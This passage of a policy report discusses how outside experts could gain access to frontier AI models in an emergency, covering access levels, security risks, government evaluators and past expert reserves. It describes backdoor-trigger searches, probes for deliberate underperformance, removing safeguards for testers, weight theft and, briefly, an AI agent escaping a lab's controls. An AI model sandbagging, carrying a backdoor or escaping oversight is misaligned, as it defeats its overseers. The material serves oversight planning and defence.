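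Officials do not think labs need a special exemption for safety work. According to Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, and Jonathan Kanter, the division's former head, says the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said in September that the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which reports his remarks, describes a Senate proposal to protect the sharing of information about loss of control and cyber or biological threats. As described, the proposal does not cover loans of staff.

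Those assurances would not stop a private lawsuit. Labs that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In March 2020 the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Even that would be too slow for a three-day emergency, so labs should ask before they need the answer. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, joint research ventures that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages, but Holland & Knight considers the Act only a partial shield.

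Labs could avoid most of these problems if each signed a release with its own staff and told the government whom it was prepared to lend, instead of making an agreement with the other labs. But a lab might then send 20 engineers to a rival and get nobody when its own model failed. An agency could reduce that risk, without requiring the labs to bargain with one another, by publishing how many experts each had released.

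## Access to unreleased models and their weights

A specialist in model backdoors might have an appointment, a clearance and her university's consent, and still be unable to help with the failed power-grid model, because only its developer can give her access to its internals. Without the developer's cooperation, she can only query the model as any customer would, or not at all if the lab has not released it. Labs also restrict which of their own employees can inspect a model's internals or copy its weights, so she may be asking for access that most of the lab's staff do not have.

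### From public use to a copy of the weights

An ordinary account is enough to reproduce a reported fault or check whether a known jailbreak still works, and it adds no new risk for the lab. An ordinary user first noticed the satellite leak. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a public model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that query caps can leave testers with too few answers for a reliable result.

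Testers with black-box access still see only inputs and outputs, but the lab can remove the safeguards for them. It can switch off the classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), show the model's full reasoning, and provide snapshots from different points in training. It can also offer a "helpful-only" version that it never trained to refuse. A tester can then find out whether a model is unable to write malware or only refuses to. In the power-grid case, snapshots might show when the model stopped recognising a certain kind of intrusion. The new risk is that a model without safeguards would also help a malicious tester, or someone who stole a tester's password, carry out a cyberattack.

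Grey-box access adds some internal signals. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. Testers who can see these probabilities, usually as logarithms called log-probabilities, need far fewer queries to measure how likely a reply is. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the replies would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester who has log-probabilities and knows which reply to look for could supply that reply, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens and work out its probability from a single query.

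Grey-box testers can often fine-tune the model too, training it further on their own data, which can reveal behaviour that ordinary questions miss. Access to log-probabilities and fine-tuning can both expose secrets. With enough log-probabilities, an outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and criminals who stole a fine-tuning dataset could learn from it how to remove the model's safeguards.

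White-box access lets researchers read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. It also lets them see gradients, which show how a small change in one number would affect the output. This matters for the power grid because black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. A trigger of three tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10¹⁵ possible forms, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years. Researchers can use gradients to steer the search towards inputs that make the suspicious behaviour more likely, although they may still miss a well-hidden trigger. They can also train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in the activations, to detect whether a model is deliberately underperforming. For the lab, white-box access increases the risk that someone will reconstruct parts of the model, possibly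 including some of its weights.

A researcher with a copy of the weights can run the model anywhere and change anything in it. This would suit a classified site with no internet connection, and it might be the only option if attackers had taken over the lab's own systems. But the lab cannot take back a copy the way it can close an account. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026).

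### What outside evaluators receive

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock's team tried to define it by surveying published evaluation reports, existing standards, and examples of access that labs had given. They then reviewed research on open-weight models, which anyone can download, to see what deeper access makes possible, and discussed the categories of access with experts.

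The resulting scheme measures model access, information about the model, and time separately, because more of one does not fully replace another. A complete description of the training data, for example, would not make a backdoor easy to find by asking questions. Three access levels combine the measures:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks tokens | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the safety classifiers |
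| Information | Outline of the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, details of safeguards | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | Adds the contents of datasets, full internal test reports and staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | The largest jumps, or when the release decision depends on the result |

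Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Real evaluations often fall short of even Level 1. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, about a quarter of the time given in the code. The researchers found no lab that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and none that had let outsiders try white-box methods on a closed model. Level 2 combines features that labs offered on different occasions, and the researchers argue that labs could offer all of them now without serious security risks.

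These findings rest on public information, so private arrangements may have given outsiders more access. But even employee-like access, such as METR had at Anthropic, does not necessarily include a model's activations and gradients. The power-grid case may therefore require tools that no outsider was publicly known to have used on a closed frontier model by the start of 2026.

The levels suit planned tests before a release better than emergencies, because 20 business days are not available when a decision is due in three. Deeper model access can partly make up for lost time, since log-probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer answers. But white-box tools take longer to use well, and a visitor with three days will not get through a full set of internal reports. A lab in that position could provide log-probabilities immediately and select the few documents relevant to the fault.

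### The RUSI framework for secure access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, approached the same problem from the security side. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, policy experts and staff from frontier labs. They consulted 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. Their framework covers companies and independent researchers who evaluate closed models. It leaves out government regulators, although a password stolen from a federal tester would be just as useful to an attacker.

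Its main product is a matrix that rates types of access against security risks. "High" means the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, "medium" means it meaningfully helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives the ratings that matter most for a surge.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen login |
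|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even black-box access carries a medium risk of theft, because the model's answers can be used to train another model to imitate it (distillation). The framework rates the ability to change internals as the most dangerous type of access overall, but an expert removing a backdoor in an emergency would need it, because the repair means changing the model. A lab could let the visitor work on a separate copy on the lab's servers and have its staff test the repair before applying it to the version customers use.

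The ratings are expert judgements, which RUSI calls indicative. They are not probabilities, and most of the incidents behind them did not involve an evaluator. In one, a former Google employee was charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. The matrix is therefore better for choosing precautions than for deciding whether a particular expert is worth the risk. It also leaves out the harm from refusing access, which in an emergency could be much greater than the harm from a leak.

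For each risk, Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual precautions. Developers are responsible for the technical ones and share most of the others with evaluators. They also recommend joint work to agree on common terms for access, develop shared security practices, and revise the framework as incidents occur. When they wrote, they found no international standard, and labs were still deciding on access case by case. During a surge, lawyers and security staff would have to settle these questions while the experts waited.

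### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Outside experts also need good AI tools to work quickly. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that lab employees will increasingly have much better ones. It lists five causes, starting with the most serious: labs may permanently withhold their best models, release them months late, add safeguards that staff can avoid, charge too much for heavy use, or not share the best methods for adapting them. Its guess is that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

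The same delay in access matters more as progress speeds up. The essay uses the AI Futures Project's forecasts of how many times faster AI would make software research. Each ratio below is the insiders' speed-up divided by the speed-up of outsiders whose models are three months older.

| Forecast date | Insiders' speed-up | Outsiders' speed-up | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | 1.4 to 1 |
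| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 9 to 1 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 to 1 |

If these forecasts were right, giving outsiders the newest models could help more than hiring ten times as many outsiders, as the essay suggests. But this result depends on progress accelerating very steeply, and the essay acknowledges that the figures probably overstate the gap, because AI helps less with much of outsiders' work than it does with software. Some of the shorter-term concerns it raised have since eased. When it was written, the June 2026 export order still kept Claude Fable 5 from the public, and the essay correctly predicted a release within weeks.

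The essay predicts that safeguards will matter little, but several researchers who commented on it disagreed. One said that restrictions on cybersecurity questions had been a huge problem for research on AI control, the study of how to contain a model that may be trying to cause harm. Another said that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, did not have access to a version of Fable without its limits on AI research. By contrast, OpenAI removed the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol for METR's pre-release evaluation. Existing programmes for vetted users mostly cover cybersecurity, and the commenters knew of none that lifted the limits on AI research.

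They also disagreed about whether evaluators should reveal what access they have. Secrecy makes evaluators less obvious targets for hackers and spares labs requests from other groups for the same terms. But it makes it harder for the public to learn that an important evaluator has been denied access. An agency planning a surge needs to know in advance what access each evaluator has, even if the list stays confidential, because an expert who can only chat with a model cannot do the same job as one who can already fine-tune it.

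To close the gap, outsiders would need two kinds of access. Using AI well requires the strongest model, with few refusals and enough computing time. To study a model that has failed, they need to be able to fine-tune it and inspect its internals, even if it is old or weak. This second kind of access is more urgent in a crisis. The essay mainly proposes the first, which would help less in the power-grid case because the experts could use another company's model as their assistant.

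The best argument for general access is that most companies' safety researchers will probably be outside the leading lab when a crisis comes. One commenter added that even the leading lab might restrict its best model to a small group of employees. In that case, the same technical protections could cover both employees and outsiders, and admitting one outsider for every five employees would increase the number of people the lab had to trust by only a fifth.

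### Theft, secrets, misuse and staff time

Labs have good reasons for caution. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and Hurel's team notes that researchers have documented dozens of ways to attack them. In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company willing to accept that delay is unlikely to give an outsider its weights because an agency says the matter is urgent. Visiting experts could also carry ideas to other labs, even unintentionally, and hosting them takes time from employees who would already be busy in an emergency.

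A secure room in the lab's building is a good defence against copying. Visitors leave their phones outside, use a lab computer with no wireless connection, and work under escort while software records what they open. Other industries already protect sensitive documents this way, and a lab could prepare a basic version within days. But the expert has to travel, and an employee may have to be there all day. Visitors will also remember some of what they saw, and the lab has to rely on the confidentiality agreement to stop them from disclosing it.

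Remote white-box tools let outsiders send instructions to a model and receive its activations or gradients while the weights stay on the lab's servers. They are the best protection against theft for work that lasts more than a few days, and many experts can use them at once. The lab still needs to carefully limit what data leaves its servers. A model with a trillion two-byte parameters has two terabytes of weights. If the lab capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, copying them would take about 18 days, long enough for someone to notice. But the cap would also slow honest research. If the model had 100 layers and computed 16,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token, the activations for a single 1,000-token conversation would take 43 minutes to download. Experts would therefore have to analyse the activations on the lab's computers and download only the results.

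Stronger privacy technology is not ready to replace this arrangement. One example is a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that can run an evaluator's test on a lab's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools need to become more efficient for very large computations, and enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time. A team could arrange that for a scheduled test, but it would be inconvenient while the lab's engineers were in the middle of a repair.

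In a supervised session, the expert decides what to try and a lab employee types the commands. This is the quickest arrangement to start, since the expert doesn't need an account or any knowledge of the lab's software. It also limits misuse, because the employee can refuse a dangerous request. However, each expert needs one employee's full attention and loses some independence. The lab learns of the expert's suspicions immediately, and an employee who wanted to protect the company could steer the search away from something embarrassing. An agency could reduce that risk by sending two experts, keeping its own record of each command, and repeating a few tests later through a remote tool.

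In a three-day emergency, a supervised session is the realistic choice. By the second or third week, remote tools would be worth the effort if the lab had already built them for its own researchers. Only a few tasks justify handing over the weights, and a lab could reasonably insist that a government agency hold them rather than an individual expert.

Stolen logins and forgotten accounts make all the other risks worse, and the remedies are cheap. Labs can require a physical security key as well as a password, give each visitor only the permissions the task needs, and set accounts to expire automatically. Someone needs to be responsible for each expiry date, because an account that closes on a Friday night, with nobody at work to renew it, could stop a repair halfway through.

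### What the government institutes can reach

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already have relationships with the labs, so their staff would probably be the first outsiders to get access. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). An executive order that President Trump signed shortly before 4 June 2026 set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but these are also voluntary (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The UK institute had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025.

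Past access is the clearest guide to what the two institutes can see. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, the classifiers' scores for particular inputs, details of how the safeguards worked, and lists of known weaknesses. This is more than most private evaluators get, and it would be very useful if a jailbreak caused the emergency. It would help less with a backdoor inside the model, because they found no outside evaluator, government or private, that had used white-box tools on a closed model. Government testers also do not always get more time than private ones. The British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

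An agreement with CAISI also may not cover everyone CAISI brings in. A lab that trusts the agency's regular testers could still object to a temporary appointee who will soon return to a rival. CAISI would then have to use that person as an adviser who suggests tests for permanent staff to run. If such advisers were its only outside help, the agency could have access to a model but few staff who know how to use that access fully.

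### Government evaluators inside the companies

A draft law, the SAFE AI Act, would replace these voluntary arrangements with a legal duty. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would have independent organisations do the testing.

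Resident evaluators would help in a surge because, unlike occasional testers, they would already have accounts, know the lab's software and know which engineer to ask. When a model failed, they could run the first tests within hours and tell the agency which outside specialists to call. Covering internal use also matters, because an AI agent can escape a lab's controls months before the lab sells the model.

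Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028. Only the secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, so the government could have trouble finding out what was wrong with a dangerous model it had stopped.

The other difficulty is staffing, since four evaluators at each of five frontier labs would make 20, close to CAISI's entire staff in late 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests, under which a company could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The effectiveness of such tests would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish them on time. The institute also argues that, with only about five labs to cover, government assessment could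 be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The point about independence is sound, but evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions. Moving them between labs every year would help, though they would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful each time they moved.

AI companies may let more outsiders in before any law requires it. The Super Intelligence Force set an end-of-December deadline for labs to hire outside auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The deadline follows a voluntary accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September, which included both internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further, calling for a law requiring companies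 to host independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

An earlier Anthropic draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, would let labs pay registered evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. That limit suits a scheduled audit, but in a three-day emergency evaluators could take all the available time to report.

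### The first days inside a lab

An outside expert cannot start work immediately, even at a cooperative lab. The security team has to confirm the expert's identity, create an account and issue a computer, since few labs would let someone connect a personal laptop to a frontier model. Each system may need its own permission, and an expert who can query the model but cannot open its logs will soon have to wait for another approval. The lab could avoid much of this delay by preparing a standard set of permissions for each type of task.

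Visiting experts also need computing time, which is easy to overlook. By the earlier figures, a model whose weights fill two terabytes would need at least 15 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each just to load. White-box work needs more, because the chips also have to hold activations and gradients. A visiting team would probably want its own running copy, so that its experiments don't disturb the one customers use. Someone senior would have to take those chips away from customers or a training run and decide how long the visitors could keep them.

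Outside experts may also need time to learn the lab's code. Academic researchers mostly practise white-box methods on open-weight models with public software. A frontier lab's model may have an unusual architecture and run on internal tools that visitors have never seen, so a probe that takes an afternoon to train at a university could take several days to adapt. AI coding assistants can shorten this by explaining unfamiliar software, but using the model under investigation would be unwise. If the lab suspects a backdoor in its newest model, it should give visitors an assistant from a different model family, preferably one that was not used to write the code.

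Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a dedicated liaison to manage communication and coordinate the work, a practice they take from audits in other industries. In a crisis, the people who know the system best are also the ones repairing it. If each visitor needed two hours of an engineer's time a day, ten visitors would need 20 hours a day, or two and a half full-time engineers. A good liaison would be someone who knows the code well but is not leading the repair, such as an engineer who recently moved to another team. The lab should probably start with two or three visitors and bring in more once those visitors can answer one another's questions.

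RUSI's list of precautions includes termination checklists and a search for dormant accounts, because an intruder can use a forgotten login long after the expert has left. When the work ends, the lab should collect the computer, cancel the security key, delete any copies of the model made for the visit and check that the expert's access expired automatically. Before the account closes, the expert needs to hand over their code and notes to someone who can repeat the tests, or the next team may have to start again.

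## Earlier reserves of outside experts and how they performed

Over the past 70 years, American governments have enrolled factory managers, disaster volunteers, nurses, physicists and technology executives so that outside help would be ready when needed. Each scheme arranged some of the permissions an AI expert would need, or found a quicker way to get them. Official auditors have examined two of the five schemes below in detail. Evidence on the other three is thinner, especially on whether the experts helped, because it comes mostly from news reports and the organisations that ran the schemes.

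### The executive reserve that faded away

In both world wars, company executives moved to Washington, often for little or no pay, to organise war production. President Eisenhower created the National Defense Executive Reserve in 1956 to find and train such executives before the next war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. Members would keep their ordinary jobs and take up senior federal posts in an emergency. Agencies would be able to appoint them quickly because each agency would already know whom to call and what job to give them.

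Only five of the reserve's 15 units were fully operational when auditors finished their review in February 1983, according to GAO's *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (1983). Membership had fallen from 2,492 in 1979 to 1,954 in 1982, though the eventual goal was 10,000. Only four units had assigned members both a place to report to and a job to do there. Three held regular annual training, and at most about half of the members they invited to regional meetings attended. A recruitment campaign in late 1982 drew as many as 2,000 responses, but none of those applicants had become members by February.

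The scheme's records were also poor. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which ran it, listed 242 reservists for the Transportation Department, while the department listed 435. FEMA's entries often lacked a member's location, skills or current status, so an official who urgently needed a petroleum engineer might not have found one.

A lack of money and authority explains much of this. The participating agencies spent about $1.1 million on the reserve in 1982, less than $600 a member, and nearly all of it went to their own staff. Members or their companies paid the cost of attending training. FEMA could not order other agencies to take part, and the intelligence agencies and the State and Justice departments had no units.

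Neither GAO nor the Congressional Research Service (CRS) mentions any activation. CRS later found that no unit was active, although the law still let any agency start one. In *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history published by the Army War College, Bell suggests that a trained reserve might have helped coordinate the response to COVID-19, but nobody had set one up.

Even a functioning unit would have been legally hard to activate. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) lets an agency activate its unit only after the homeland security secretary declares in writing that an emergency affecting the national defense exists and that the agency needs the unit. The power-grid case would probably qualify, but an AI agent that had escaped one lab's controls and had not yet hurt anyone might not.

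The Pentagon is now trying to revive the reserve and invites senior civilian experts to express interest through a contact form on the Department of War's web page, *National Defense Executive Reserve (NDER)*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would rebuild the reserve around "private persons with unique expertise", a phrase the bill does not define. Another bill, H.R. 3561, addresses more of the practical barriers. It would set rules on members' clearances, pay and training, control conflicts of interest, and give members a right to return to their old jobs, according to Congress Docket's unofficial summary, *To establish a National Defense Executive Reserve, and for other purposes*.

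### Borrowing federal staff after hurricanes

After Hurricane Katrina, Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to build a Surge Capacity Force from volunteers across the federal government. Volunteers leave their usual agency for up to 45 days but stay on its payroll, and FEMA repays their overtime and travel. Because they are already federal employees, they don't need a new appointment, but their agency still has to release them, and they need some training and a background check. The target is to deploy them within 48 hours.

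DHS first used the force in 2012, when it sent more than 1,100 of its own staff to help after Hurricane Sandy. In 2017, after three hurricanes and the California wildfires, it sent 4,063 people, according to the DHS inspector general's 2020 audit, *FEMA Needs to Effectively Designate Volunteers and Manage the Surge Capacity Force*. Of these, 2,740 worked for DHS and 1,323 came from 34 other agencies.

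FEMA had prepared very differently for the two groups. It kept a list of DHS volunteers and required quarterly updates. On 28 August, with Texas flooding, more than 200 volunteers began training, and FEMA expected them in the field that week. It had cancelled other courses at its Alabama training centre to make room for them.

FEMA had no volunteer list and no firm commitments from the other agencies. Thirteen days after DHS opened the force to them, 239 of their staff had deployed (Giaritelli, 2017, *DHS has deployed 239 federal volunteers to help FEMA in hurricane-affected regions*), less than a fifth of the number who eventually went. Many officials at these agencies told the inspector general's team that they had not heard of the force before 2017. FEMA found contacts there only after activation, and the contacts did not know they were supposed to name volunteers. To make up time, FEMA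 waived the training that volunteers were supposed to complete before leaving.

This comparison is the best evidence available that a current list saves time, because the law, the manager and the disasters were the same for both groups. Other differences may also have contributed, since DHS staff answered to the secretary who activated the force, and FEMA was probably busier by the time it turned to everyone else.

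Nobody knows how useful the volunteers were, because FEMA had no formal way to collect feedback and counted the force as a success if it supplied as many people as field teams requested. FEMA's own review concluded that the force had "met its intent on injecting staff into operations", but gave no details to support this. After the audit, FEMA agreed to add a list of volunteers from outside DHS and a standard agreement for their agencies, and aimed to finish both by January 2021.

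A reserve also needs permanent staff to direct it. After hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 4% of FEMA's main disaster workforce was available to deploy, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). More than 4,300 employees left the agency in the 2025 fiscal year, and by July 2026 it had had four successive acting heads. CAISI has had similar leadership turnover and has a tiny fraction of FEMA's staff, so 50 outside experts could easily outnumber the people available to brief them.

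### Registering doctors and nurses in advance

Hospitals have to check a clinician's licence and record before letting them treat patients. A federal programme therefore helped states build registries in which health workers submit their documents before a disaster. *Augmenting the Disaster Healthcare Workforce* explains that hospitals can look up the verified details once a governor declares an emergency. The registries sort volunteers into four levels, from people who currently practise in a hospital at the top to students and retired staff without a licence at the bottom.

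New York had such a registry, ServNY, when COVID-19 arrived, but ProPublica found it unprepared for an epidemic on that scale. The state appealed to the public for help, and at least 82,000 people had volunteered by 1 April 2020, according to PBS NewsHour's *Call for virus volunteers yields army of health care workers* (2020). Few had started, because hospitals and the state were still vetting them. Babb (2020) reported in *‘I want to help, it’s frustrating’* that over 90% were still unused more than a week later, including a retired anaesthesiologist who had volunteered weeks earlier. The state eventually counted 96,000 sign-ups and connected about 12,000 of them with hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities, but officials could not tell reporters how many were actually working, according to PBS.

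The city's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, did better with a narrower scheme. It opened its own credential-checking website, aimed at emergency and intensive-care doctors, and reported that it soon had 1,000 medical providers vetted and ready to work. The hospitals knew which skills they were short of and did the checking themselves, whereas the state had collected names first and left much of the sorting until later.

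California's volunteer corps had the same trouble as New York's. Most people who enlisted were ineligible, and very few had the experience to help in intensive care, the Long Beach Post reported. A researcher told the paper that New York hospitals filled staffing gaps more often with temporary workers than with volunteers. Those workers came through recruiters who place medical staff year-round, which is an argument for using standing contracts in an AI crisis too.

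Some volunteers hesitated for reasons unrelated to credentials. One New York recruit had health insurance with a deductible of nearly $8,000. A hospital official told her by phone that public hospitals would cover her care if she fell ill, but she had nothing in writing and was still deciding whether to volunteer. An AI expert might reasonably want a written answer about who pays if a repair to the power-grid model causes a blackout.

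Israel has since simplified its checks on foreign doctors. Its health ministry dropped some of the required documents, replaced notarised copies with online verification, and issued limited emergency licences. Hospitals then trained the volunteers on the job. By August 2025 the registry held about 12,000 health workers, including 7,032 physicians, according to *The implementation of a national registry for international medical volunteers*. New York's experience suggests that not all of them may be available.

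### JASON and the risk of a single sponsor

JASON is a group of about 60 scientists, many of them physicists. They hold Top Secret clearances and spend each summer in California on studies for the Pentagon and other agencies, according to a Reuters report reposted by WNU Editor (2019). The group has existed since the early Cold War, and its members have won 11 Nobel prizes. It is the closest precedent for the proposed National AI Reserve Corps, because its members already have clearances and a contract when an agency has a question.

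MITRE, the nonprofit that runs several federal research centres, managed that contract. Agencies could use it to order up to $45 million of studies over five years, the International Business Times (2019) reported, without recruiting anyone or negotiating with 60 universities. JASON's usual pace suits the longest of the three AI deadlines, since a summer of study could help design a replacement for the grid operators' compromised model. Its members have not had to arrive within days, so their record is weak evidence of how a cleared group would perform if called in suddenly.

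JASON's weak point was its dependence on a sponsor. On 28 March 2019 the Pentagon's technology chief, Michael Griffin, moved to end the arrangement, and the contract expired three days later. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) saw the decision as part of a wider retreat from independent advice, as the Navy had also recently closed a research advisory committee. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons stepped in on 25 April. *A golden reprieve for JASON* (Gaulkin, 2019) reported that JASON was already preparing three studies for the agency, including one on the ageing of plutonium. The rescue contract ran only until the end of January 2020 (*Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, Physics World, 2019).

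Six decades of work had come within days of ending because one office declined to renew a contract. An AI reserve with a single sponsor would run the same risk, and its members' clearances could lapse if they went too long without classified work. Giving a second agency the right to place orders would be an inexpensive safeguard.

### Technology executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, from companies including Palantir, OpenAI and Meta, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Members of their new unit, Detachment 201, serve part time as senior advisers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reported that three more executives joined in June 2026, after the Army had shortened its process for commissioning skilled civilians by about a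 year.

A commission deals with two barriers, because it is a legal appointment and comes with the usual job protection for military reservists. It also brings requirements that an AI researcher might find odd, such as a fitness test and the Army's height and weight limits.

The Army recruited the four executives as officers before it had settled the ethics rules for them. A month after the ceremony, they still had no assignments, and an Army spokesman said that its lawyers would work out what counted as a conflict of interest, according to Defense One (2025). In anonymous interviews, nearly two dozen people, including defence analysts, raised concerns about officers who had a financial stake in companies that sell to the military. The Army replied that the executives would not make purchasing decisions. That answered only part of the objection, because an adviser who helps decide what the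 Army needs can influence a purchase before anyone chooses a supplier.

By June 2026 the rules were much firmer. A spokesman told DefenseScoop that members must file a confidential financial disclosure, stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, and have lawyers review every task. They have no part in choosing suppliers.

These rules reduce the risk of bias, but they also keep experts away from the subjects they know best. The Army's technology chief said that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, is not allowed to work on any AI programme as a reservist but had been very helpful on managing talent. A lab's employees would probably have to stay away from their employer's models, as in the Tech Force.

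The Army credits the first four officers with advice on munitions supply chains, counter-drone technology and autonomous vehicles, but has released few details. None of this was emergency work, and seven people are too few to show whether the approach could supply a surge of experts.

### What an AI reserve could copy

The table sets out what each scheme offers to an AI reserve and which problem would remain.

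| Scheme | Worth copying | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Executive reserve | Assigning each member a job before the crisis | Members need clearances, and a lab must open its model to them |
| Surge Capacity Force | Usual employer keeps paying; list updated every quarter | A private employer can refuse to release its staff |
| Medical registries | Checking credentials in advance; sorting people by recent practice | AI has no licence to check |
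| JASON | Standing clearances and one contract for the whole group | Members work to a timetable of months |
| Detachment 201 | A direct appointment with job protection | Company staff must stay away from their employer's models |

The comparison with medicine is misleading because AI researchers have no equivalent of a medical licence or speciality. A hospital can rely on a licence as evidence that a stranger has met a minimum standard, and can tell from a speciality roughly what the person can do. A doctorate in machine learning does not show that someone can find a backdoor, and some people who can find one have no doctorate. The Institute for Law & AI adds that government hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates quickly, and that agencies could end up competing for the same few people in a crisis.

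A substitute could be modelled on the registries' top level, which depends on a hospital's current trust in the clinician as well as on the licence. For AI, the equivalent would be a record that a lab or government institute has recently let the person run a particular kind of test on its models. This would favour well-connected people, so independent researchers would need another way to prove themselves, such as a timed exercise on an open-weight model with a planted fault. The field is small enough that a panel of specialists could assess a few hundred AI researchers one by one, whereas New York had to sort through 96,000 strangers.

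Access to the model is a bigger gap in the comparison. FEMA runs the operation its volunteers join, a hospital that asks for nurses has patients waiting for them, and JASON's sponsors can share their own secrets. The work in these cases didn't depend on a private company that might prefer to keep outsiders away. The record of the five schemes therefore supports preparing people in advance, but it doesn't show how to get them into a lab.

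Employers would behave differently too. In 2017 the agencies lending and receiving staff belonged to the same government, and a flood in Texas did not make a tax official more needed in their usual job. A lab may want to keep its researchers in a crisis. Medicine is closer to AI in this respect, because an epidemic raises demand for nurses everywhere at once. The workers who responded to New York's call were mostly people no hospital was relying on, such as recent retirees and people between jobs. Few AI researchers are retired, and knowledge of frontier models goes out of date much faster than knowledge of how to run a ventilator.

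Planners also need to estimate how many people on a list will actually serve. If an agency needs 20 specialists and half of its reservists respond, roughly the best attendance at the executive reserve's regional training, it needs 40 names. In New York, about one volunteer in eight was connected with a hospital or other facility, and at that rate the agency would need 160. An AI reserve whose members had each agreed to serve would probably do better than New York's open appeal, but refusals by employers could lower its rate. An unannounced practice call once a year would give a more reliable estimate than either precedent.

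## Clearing an AI expert reserve in advance

If a Top Secret clearance takes eight months, an agency has to request it well before an emergency for the expert to be cleared in time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose a National AI Reserve Corps, whose members would keep their ordinary jobs but would already have a clearance, an appointment and some practice at working together. It is the most ambitious of the six recommendations in their report, and the only one they think might be enough by itself.

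### How the corps would work

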